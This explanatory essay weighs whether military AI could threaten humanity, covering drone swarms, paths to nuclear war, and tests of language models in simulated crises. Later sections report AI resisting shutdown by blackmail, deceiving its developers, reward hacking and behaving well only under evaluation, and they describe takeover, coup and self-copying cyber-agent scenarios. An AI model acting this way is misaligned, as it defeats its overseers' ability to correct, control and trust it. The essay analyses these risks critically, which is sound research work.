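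Maas and colleagues doubted that attackers could get round this with the clouds of billions of insect-sized drones that some writers imagine. They thought such small drones would lack the power, range, computing and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance.

All of these market figures date from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the estimate for attack drones is now too low. Drones for war have multiplied much faster than Maas and colleagues assumed, and by October 2025 Scharre was describing tens of thousands of them on the front lines of that war alone. The consumer boom that Turchin expected to drive prices down was far smaller than his source projected. He cited a 2016 projection that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021, about thirteen times the number that Maas and colleagues give for 2020.

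Their cost argument does not depend on the drone market in the same way. They collected published prices for nuclear weapons to compare with Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death. In the table, they divided those prices by the 200,000 deaths in his San Francisco example.

| Weapon | Published cost | Cost per death at 200,000 deaths per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| American B61 bomb, without the aircraft | $4.9 million | $25 |
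| Minuteman III missile with three warheads | $48.5 million | $81 |
| North Korean warhead | $18 million to $53 million | $90 to $265 |
| Small armed drones (Aguirre) | $100 each | $400 |

The comparison makes nuclear weapons look cheaper than they are, because it assumes that every warhead arrives and again leaves out development costs. If half the warheads failed, the most expensive North Korean one would cost more per death than the drones. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. They also cited a 1969 United Nations study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties over a given area at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological. They warned that these figures are probably far out of date.

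Maas and colleagues therefore expect nuclear powers to keep their existing deterrents and add drones to them. Cost is one reason for states without nuclear weapons to choose drones. Another is that they can make drones without materials that other governments control, such as enriched uranium. Maas and colleagues think terrorists are unlikely to be able to mount a global attack and would struggle to hide their preparations.

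They left some exceptions open. An attacker might use drones against infrastructure that many lives depend on, although other weapons could do the same. A government might also use autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide at home, where it would not face a foreign army. This is a gap in their argument, because a genocide inside one country could kill several million people without meeting their definition of a global catastrophe.

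### Larger weapons, deterrent stockpiles and robot armies

Both arguments are based on roughly one death per drone. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that a larger drone could carry weapons that kill dozens or even thousands of people, but argued that the attacker would then run short of those weapons instead of drones. Turchin thought a drone able to kill 10 to 100 unprotected people would weigh at least 10 kilograms, or between 100 grams and a kilogram per death. His small drones weigh 100 grams each. Larger drones would therefore reduce the number of aircraft but not the total weight to be moved, and Turchin expected them to be easier to shoot down.

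A better answer to the doubts about production is that states might stockpile drones for deterrence. States in an arms race build far more weapons than a single attack would require, because they expect to lose many of them to an enemy's first strike and defences. Turchin estimated that the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew to about 100 times the size needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. A drone race might produce a similar excess without anyone planning to kill billions. Maas and colleagues also acknowledged that governments could increase production quickly if they believed swarms would decide a war between major powers. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

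Choussat, in *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, suggests that falling costs could tempt states to build indiscriminate drones as a deterrent. One commenter agreed that they might appeal to a weak state, which could threaten devastating retaliation without the wider destruction of nuclear weapons. Others objected that anyone willing to kill civilians at random has cheaper ways to do it, such as bombing a city or cutting off its supplies. Choussat replied that drones can threaten far more people than ordinary explosives of the same size. If he is right, the million deaths that Maas and colleagues thought out of reach become much more plausible. Extinction does not become much more plausible, because a stockpile meant to deter an enemy is built to reach that enemy's cities and has no need to reach remote settlements in neutral countries.

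In Turchin's most serious scenario, one or more governments already have a huge robot army, and a mistaken order or a hacker could turn it on civilians. The army would supply the numbers, and nobody would have to want humanity to die out. Turchin reduced the program needed to an instruction to find a human, kill that human and repeat. He compared the risk of an accidental launch to the near misses with nuclear weapons.

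The drones would still have to be deployed wherever people live. Turchin suggested that governments might send them to remote regions to hunt terrorists, drug traffickers and people developing biological weapons. A worldwide robotic police force would be more dangerous than a stockpile in a warehouse because many of the drones would already be in place if something went wrong. But it would take years to build, and other governments would see it happening. Turchin also mentioned simple safeguards that would limit an accident, such as drones that switch off after ten hours or cannot leave a set area. A hacker might remove these limits, but would have to do so on most of the drones before their owners noticed.

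Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a long and difficult effort. A robot army that nobody could recall might keep killing for a while without that effort. But if it depended on people for fuel, repairs and replacements, it would wear out as those people died, and people in the most remote places would only have to outlast it.

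## The case that military AI endangers humanity by causing a great war

Governments have long had plans for killing far more people than any drone swarm could today. A 1955 plan by the US Strategic Air Command could have killed 60 million people in the Soviet Union. A 1962 plan to use the entire American arsenal would have killed an estimated 285 million in the Soviet bloc and China. Maas and colleagues cite these figures to explain why nuclear weapons are the more likely way for military AI to cause a global catastrophe.

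Some people who doubt that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity directly take seriously the risk that they could cause a great war. Paul Scharre dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction, but his doctoral thesis, which Aguirre quotes, concludes that widespread autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability because they might attack when nobody intended it.

### How AI could start a war or widen one

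A government that attacks with machines risks fewer of its own soldiers. *AI Race*, part of an overview of catastrophic risks from AI, argues that this removes a major restraint on leaders, since public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise. Remotely flown drones offer the same advantage on a smaller scale. Aguirre adds that more precise weapons kill fewer bystanders, which makes a strike easier to approve. He concedes in a footnote that small drones with human pilots would give the United States most of this advantage, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove the temptation to strike.

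New weapons also make it harder to judge who would win. A smaller state that adopts AI quickly might overtake a richer rival, and neither could be sure until they fought. Either might then start a war that it wrongly expected to win.

Once fighting begins, AI may leave people less time to stop it. If one side's software can identify and attack targets within seconds, the other side has a reason to let its own software respond without waiting for an officer. *AI Race* gives the early example of MonsterMind, an American program revealed by a leak in 2014. It could detect a cyberattack, block it and launch one in return with no human involvement. If two rivals both retaliated automatically, a single false alarm could set off a series of real attacks.

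*AI Race* calls the result a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Unlike the fall in share prices, which was soon reversed, the deaths in a flash war would be permanent.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, explains in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* why nobody can predict how opposing autonomous weapons will behave when they meet. Each military keeps its combat software secret, because an enemy who knew the rules could exploit them, so neither side can test its weapons against the other's. Sharkey compares this with the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon in April 2011. Each program was simple and predictable on its own, but each raised its price whenever the other did, and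 within a week the price of a book that usually sold for about $50 reached $23,698,655.93.

A maximum price would have stopped the booksellers' programs, and a military could likewise limit how far its weapons may go without new orders. Aguirre objects that such limits are a disadvantage in battle. Commanders want weapons whose behavior they can predict but the enemy cannot, and an enemy who learns when a weapon will hold back can exploit this.

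In a scenario Sharkey sets in 2040, a faulty sensor causes a robot tank on Russia's border to shoot down an airliner. Thousands of other tanks advance, NATO's machines respond in less than ten seconds, and jamming prevents either side from recalling its weapons. Within 22 minutes the tanks are nearing Helsinki and Kyiv, and leaders are considering nuclear weapons. The timing is doubtful, since a tank moving at 70 kilometres an hour would cover only about 26 kilometres in 22 minutes. Both sides would also need to have authorised their machines to start a large battle. But aircraft and missiles could cross a border much faster than tanks, and the leaders in the scenario face the real difficulty of not knowing whether the other side meant to attack.

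AI could also give a nuclear power a reason to strike first. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, and missile submarines help guarantee this because they are hard to find. Maas and colleagues warn that cheaper and better autonomous naval drones might track them. A state that believed it could destroy all of its rival's submarines would have less fear of retaliation. The rival might then decide to fire its missiles before it lost them. This could happen even if neither government wanted a nuclear war and the drones worked less well than both sides believed.

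### Six routes to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Several involve the command system, which includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the links that carry orders, and the people who make decisions and carry them out.

- AI could make part of the decision to launch, or choose the targets. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's nuclear arsenal almost automatically if its sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A small number of people remained part of the process.
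- AI could put leaders under more time pressure. A president who thinks that enemy software can organise a strike within minutes may act on a radar warning without waiting for a second source. The belief is enough, whether or not the software exists.
- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on. Software that mismanaged an electricity grid, for example, could cut the power to a warning radar in the middle of a crisis.
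- AI could corrupt the information that reaches leaders. A third country might forge a video of a general ordering an attack, hoping to provoke a war between two of its rivals.
- AI could help hackers break into the command system. Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, so a cyberattack aimed at conventional forces might look like an attempt to disable the nuclear ones.
- AI elsewhere in the armed forces could upset the nuclear balance. Autonomous drones can stay near a rival's nuclear weapons for a long time. Even if their only task is to watch, the rival may take them for scouts preparing a first strike.

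The power cut and the forged video are illustrations, since Maas and colleagues describe those dangers only in general terms. They call all six scenarios hypothetical and give no probabilities. Writing in 2023, they knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI in offensive cyber operations. They also reported doubts that machine learning could soon help target nuclear forces, because there are too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train it on.

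The case covers both wars that a leader starts deliberately, to gain an advantage, and wars that result from a mistake. A mistake could come from false information, a third party's interference, or a combination of technical failure and human error. The same technology can lead to both kinds of war. The owner of drones that track submarines could become convinced that a first strike would succeed, and a false reading from the same drones could cause a panic.

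The danger depends on the country. Missiles ready to launch immediately leave less time to discover a mistake, and new software may work badly with old command systems. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons only at sea, under a separate command system, so a cyberattack on its conventional forces should be harder to mistake for a nuclear threat. China, by contrast, has nuclear forces on land and at sea that can also serve conventional purposes.

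### The cost of a small increase in risk

Aguirre's estimate of 500,000 to roughly 150 million extra expected deaths assumes that autonomous weapons raise the probability of nuclear war by a tenth. The sceptic who debated him under the essay thought both ends of that range were implausible, because one multiplies the two lowest estimates and the other the two highest, and he preferred to multiply the middle values. He also estimated that automation would save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it prevented a quarter of the deaths in wars involving states, which were killing about 87,000 people a year. The last column of the table shows how large an increase in the risk of nuclear war would cancel that benefit.

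| | Probability of nuclear war | Deaths in the war | Extra expected deaths if the risk rises by a tenth | Relative rise that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimates | 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| Middle values | 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| Highest estimates | 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

Using the middle estimates, autonomous weapons would cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the probability of nuclear war from 10 percent to 10.02 percent, a change too small to measure. If they raised it by a tenth, they would still save lives overall only under the lowest estimates. The sceptic still thought a tenth was too pessimistic, but he came to agree that the effect on nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects they had discussed.

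The same arithmetic applies if AI makes nuclear war less likely. With the middle values, reducing the risk by a tenth would save 40 million expected lives. The calculation is therefore a good reason to find out whether military AI raises or lowers the risk, but Aguirre's answer comes from his arguments about escalation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves in a crisis by asking language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make decisions. These experiments are relevant to software that advises leaders but have little bearing on the software inside a drone.

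In 2024 Rivera and colleagues placed several AI models in conflicts between invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. Few studies in the field compare models with people, and later researchers summarise the result of this one differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they can be more aggressive.

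Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran games in which two AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told that this was an accident.

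At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which could destroy a country. Each model played 14 sides in total, including both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
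|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

There were so few games that a single one changes a model's rate by 7 percentage points. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the other features of those scenarios. Still, the result suggests that a model can appear restrained in one test and behave very differently when it is about to lose.

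Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after an action at the nuclear level. No model ever chose any of the eight possible concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender, although the models did sometimes reduce the violence.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. In August 2026 they reported about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model recommended one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Random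 choices would have produced 40 percent. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It used nuclear weapons with 64 percent of the sides it played in Payne's games, but recommended using them in less than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and an answer offers only one. In Payne's games, the model also had an opponent to defeat. The difference between the results is a reason not to treat either number as the rate at which a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis.

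The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack.

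Some AI models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues. The finding comes from the experiment behind *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which nine models each made a single decision in the tenth round of a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were always the same. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researcher presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Such tests may therefore miss refusals that would occur in real use.

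None of the three 2026 experiments included human players for comparison. Payne instead compares his results with history, in which no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers a less comforting explanation, that people have never faced enough pressure to break the taboo. Experts playing his 21 games under the same rules might also use nuclear weapons often, since nobody dies in a game and every game produced a winner.

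A real president has advisers, allies and generals, can ask for more information, and knows that the decision may kill his own family, whereas the models in these experiments either decided alone or picked from a short list. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the list in a small follow-up test, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them. A military would also give a model its own instructions and documents, which could make it more or less cautious. Above all, the experiments do not measure whether a model's advice would change a human leader's decision. They are good evidence that current models give unreliable advice about nuclear crises, but weak evidence about how likely that advice is to start a war.

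### Human control and the case for stability

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Maas and colleagues found little serious interest in automating nuclear launches. Some American commentators had called for a US version of Dead Hand, but senior defence officials insisted that a human would always take part in the decision.

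If governments keep this promise, no machine will order a launch entirely on its own, but a person could still order one because of a false alarm, a forged video or bad advice from a model. The other five routes that Maas and colleagues describe are therefore still possible.

The best-known false alarm shows both the value and the weakness of human control. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow, saw his computer report five American missiles, one after another. He reported a false alarm, though he could not be certain it was one. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile engines. *AI Race* claims that a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had passed on the warning, although his superiors would still have had to believe it. Sharkey writes that an autonomous system would have decided to fire, but that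 would depend on its design. Its engineers could have required confirmation from a second type of sensor.

Petrov also had time to think. Sharkey says that people who decide in less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. Requiring a human to approve a launch offers much less protection if that person has only a few seconds to decide.

AI might also make such mistakes rarer. Better software could have recognised the sunlight, and Petrov would then have had no alarm to judge. If a computer could analyse a warning in seconds, leaders could spend the remaining minutes checking it and talking to the other side, though a military that feared a surprise attack might instead fire sooner. The technology that distinguishes a missile from a reflection may also help to find submarines, which would weaken deterrence.

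The sceptic who debated Aguirre thought that robots could calm a crisis in another way. If the first losses are machines, a government has no dead soldiers to avenge and may find it easier to hold back. The opposing argument is that leaders will attack more readily when they risk no lives. Both could be true. There could be more small clashes, with a smaller share of them growing into wars, and the total risk would depend on which effect was stronger. The sceptic also argued that governments go to war mainly over national interests, and he saw no sign in history that more precise weapons had made them much more willing to fight.

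He pointed out that people have often been wrong about how new weapons would change war. Aguirre agreed, but took this as a reason for caution. Both responses are reasonable because the evidence on either side is mostly analogies, such as the Flash Crash, and incidents that ended without a war.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that promises of human control will last. *AI Race* describes leaders who believe that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that refusing carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10 percent risk. In this scenario, every government would prefer a world with less automation, but none trusts its rivals to hold back, and people gradually lose control of the weapons. Maas and colleagues add that such a race could lead militaries to adopt AI before it is safe. The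 numbers in *AI Race* are invented, and automating weapons would look much worse if the chance of defeat were smaller. Agreements that let rivals check one another's systems would also weaken the motive to automate.

### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but it is much less certain that it could end humanity. That depends partly on nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other climate scientists have estimated that 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas would produce enough smoke to cripple farming around the world. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States and China would harvest 20 to 40 percent less maize and wheat over the first five years, and that up to two billion people could face starvation. A war between the United States and Russia could have far worse effects.

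Other researchers dispute these models. The amount of smoke depends on which targets burn, and an all-out nuclear war has never happened, so nobody can check the predictions against experience. A commenter on Aguirre's essay, who had just joined the research organisation Rethink Priorities, objected to treating nuclear winter as settled. Aguirre accepted the point but still thought a successful all-out first strike would be at least 50 percent likely to bring down the attacker's own civilisation.

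Even a nuclear war as deadly as the severe estimates suggest may not cause extinction. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity would probably survive a collapse that killed more than 90 percent of people, or even more than 99.99 percent. Vermeer's team at RAND reached a similar conclusion. Others reply that the survivors might gradually die out, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. If they are right, a nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived its first year.

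## The case that the danger lies in advanced AI commanding the weapons

Two of the best arguments against drone swarms causing human extinction assume that people control the drones. Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, and a human attacker needs living workers to build, repair and transport the weapons. These limits might not apply to an AI that could run both an army and its factories. Some researchers therefore worry less about what the weapons can do than about who or what commands them.

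People who make this case have different dangers in mind. A misaligned AI might seize weapons that governments had built for their own use. A few people might use an army of obedient robots to take power. A military might also lose control of an AI that attacks electricity and water systems through computer networks, without physical weapons.

### A misaligned AI that seizes the weapons

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that an AI able to improve itself would probably seek military power whatever its ultimate goal. They start with a goal that has no limit in space or time, such as making as many people as possible happy. Anyone who could switch the AI off, or build a rival with a different goal, could stop it from succeeding, so it would gain from being able to defeat them. This holds even for a benevolent AI, which might sacrifice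 some lives for what it calculated was a much greater good. They define militarisation as acquiring the means to kill opponents or change their will without negotiating, which includes hacking and does not necessarily require tanks or drones.

The AI's opponents would include its own developers, governments, other research teams and other AIs. How violent the struggle became would depend largely on the AI's lead. Turchin and Denkenberger suppose that 1,000 teams would each succeed at a random time within one year, which gives an average gap of eight or nine hours between the first AI and the second. They concede that most teams are not trying to build general AI. With ten serious competitors, the same reasoning gives an average gap of about a month, which might be long enough for a rapidly improving AI to pull far ahead.

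An AI with a long lead over its rivals might win without killing anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI with close rivals and little time to plan would be more likely to use crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or infecting existing robots with a computer virus. Autonomous weapons would therefore matter most to an AI that could seize them but still needed them to win.

They also suggest that autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI, because failures in other parts could have much wider effects, even if the AI cannot improve itself. A drone that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may kill one person. A planning program that wrongly advises a government to strike first could start a war, and a program that controls all of a country's forces could send the same wrong order to every unit. If the commanding AI crashed, the weapons might keep fighting.

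Autonomous weapons play only a secondary part in the best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In its darker ending, an arms race between the United States and China gives their AIs a reason to build huge numbers of robots and weapons. The AIs then arrange a peace that serves their own aims. Once the robots can run the economy, the AI in charge kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the scattered survivors, whom a human attacker would struggle to find. The drones do this only after governments have handed over nearly everything else. The scenario describes how such a takeover might happen, but it is not independent evidence that any step would occur.

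In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, doubts the theory that AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks its supporters mistake a loose argument about incentives for proof and wrongly assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal. In Anthropic's research, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

This makes the models' behaviour harder to predict, which worries Amodei for a different reason. In one Anthropic experiment, a model cheated on training tasks after researchers had told it not to, then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed the problem by permitting the cheating. Amodei also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some safety tests as tests, so good behaviour before release is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. These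 results support the claim that developers cannot yet reliably control their models, but they don't establish that a model would try to gain control of an army.

### An obedient army in a few people's hands

An AI that followed every order could still help a few people take over a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence. Russell had similarly argued that massacres would no longer require thousands of willing killers.

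Davidson and his co-authors describe a country that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the military is in a hurry. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority if the two conflict. Some of the robots might then obey an illegal order to seize parliament, even though the designers did not intend a coup and the software did not malfunction in any obvious way.

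The danger could also begin inside an AI company. An executive might order engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could build the same loyalty into their successors. Military robots built with such models might pass every security test and still obey the executive later. In small demonstrations, researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. An official or executive with sole access to the most capable AI might instead use it to design new weapons or hack the army's existing robots.

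Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when other forces did not intervene. A robot army could therefore be large enough for a coup long before it was large enough to threaten humanity by killing people. But all these scenarios require AI far more capable than the models available when the report appeared in April 2025, and most also require governments to put that AI in charge of important military forces.

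Amodei imagines a much larger force of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one. He writes that this force could defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. In the United States, that would take more than 300 million drones at one per citizen, plus others to replace those that were recharging.

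Amodei's main fear about these weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person, or a handful, could operate the whole army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a more direct role in overseeing it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for such remedies than for its warnings.

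A country facing a drone army could threaten nuclear retaliation, but Amodei isn't sure the threat would work. Powerful AI might find the country's submarines, manipulate the people who operate its nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. The attacker might also call the bluff, since a government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over an invasion by drones. He admits that the AI might be incapable of any of this, in which case the deterrent would still hold.

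Amodei wants democracies to have such weapons, within limits, because he expects that only comparably powerful AI could stop an autocracy that had them. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is strange because Amodei says the most likely victims of Chinese AI repression are the Chinese people. Arming the United States would do little to protect them. It could still protect other countries from invasion, but it would also create the kind of army that Amodei fears a democratic leader might turn on the public. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the question because Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

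Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It believes precautions like these could make the risk very low if work on them starts early.

A successful coup would threaten human survival mainly if the new rulers committed atrocities on a vast scale or lost control of the AI that had put them in power. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report *AI-enabled coups* thought the loss of control quite likely, because anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could wait for an ambitious general to give it control of an army, which would be much easier than taking control on its own. Turchin and Denkenberger had similarly expected an AI that worked with its owners to beat one that first had to escape from them,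 and thought it might turn on its owners after their joint victory.

### Military agents that attack infrastructure

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that attention to killer robots has distracted people from the greater danger of military cyber agents. These are AI programs that would break into an enemy's computers by planning and carrying out a series of actions on their own. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim them at electricity, fuel and water because the threat of civilian deaths gives a government leverage.

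They liken a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, because a robot that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition or breaks down. Software doesn't need fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself. If an agent spread parts of itself across computers in many countries, with backup copies of each part, defenders would have to find every one and might never be sure they had found them all.

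Small states might find these agents especially attractive. A government that could not afford nuclear weapons might build a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Its rivals would then have a reason to deploy their own agents before testing them properly.

In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Dubber and Lazar thought AI tools could already do most of the separate tasks in a cyberattack but could not yet reliably plan one from beginning to end. They also accepted that an AI spread across distant computers would run slowly. They regarded both as engineering problems that a well-funded state might solve within a few years.

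Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that such agents would be too fragile by arguing that a computer network is an easier environment than a battlefield. Data travels in standard, labeled formats, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a blurred image or a noisy street. The 2017 malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage worldwide, although neither could adapt to what it encountered. Defenders might also miss the traffic from copying a large model, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from company networks without being promptly detected. A ban would be hard to verify because a state's methods of attack would become useless once it revealed them.

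The argument that such damage would lead to mass death is much less developed. WannaCry and NotPetya are evidence of financial loss. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how many people would die if electricity or water failed, or how long the failure would have to last. They give the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, as an example from the lower end of catastrophic risk. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, more than four times as many. Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

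An agent that attacked infrastructure everywhere would also damage its own means of survival, because it needs working computers and the electricity to run them. It could spare some power stations or use sites with their own generators, but it would still need somebody to maintain them.

The comparison with physical weapons is also rather one-sided, because it sets a single rogue machine against a network of copies. If thousands of drones ran the same faulty software, or one hacker gained access to all of them, the result could be far worse than an industrial accident, though the drones would still need fuel and ammunition. The hacker might even be a cyber agent, which would then gain the direct means of killing that it had lacked.

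### What laboratory experiments show about control

Dubber and Lazar also warn that an agent could break out of the system in which its developers were testing it. Amodei describes laboratory experiments that bear on whether developers can count on a model to accept their control. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. Leading models from other companies often did the same. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it then deceived the company's employees and worked against their instructions.

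Testing may not reveal such behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it treated a test as real use, it behaved worse. A military could therefore approve a cyber agent that behaved well only while someone was evaluating it.

Critics object that researchers put the models in artificial situations that practically invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. He points out that the model which turned destructive after cheating did so in training environments Anthropic actually uses.

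The experiments are good evidence that models can deceive people and disregard instructions, but much weaker evidence that they could take control of weapons. A model that resists a shutdown would still have to break into outside computers, keep running there after its developer noticed, and gain control of an army.

Amodei reports that AI has already led real-world cyberattacks, including large attacks and state-sponsored espionage. He treats these as cases of people misusing AI, so they are evidence of what models can do to computer networks, but not of models escaping human control.

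### What RAND thinks an AI would need

Vermeer's study at RAND asked whether an AI could exterminate humanity if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. His team of three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, counted only the death of every human being as success. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) calls the work a set of simulations, but Vermeer describes three people reasoning through scenarios, so the findings are expert judgements, not the output of a model.

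The team had found engineered disease a more plausible extinction threat than nuclear war. It concluded that ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles, but that some industrial gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes could be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic made each year. The AI would have to get the gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

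In Scientific American, Vermeer listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of them.

- The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. Models have deceived people in experiments, but secretly building an industry would mean deceiving far more people for much longer.
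- It would have to keep going without human support.

A robot army could help meet two of these requirements. It would already be a deadly physical system under software control, and it could pursue isolated communities a disease had missed. The study did not examine drones, so it doesn't show whether they could do this.

Vermeer concluded that it would be immensely difficult, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction, and that somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposed halting AI development, because people value its benefits. He preferred measures that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics.

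Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control of the world would not need a special weapon. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled the population. The AI would also be in no hurry, since it might stay in power for billions of years.

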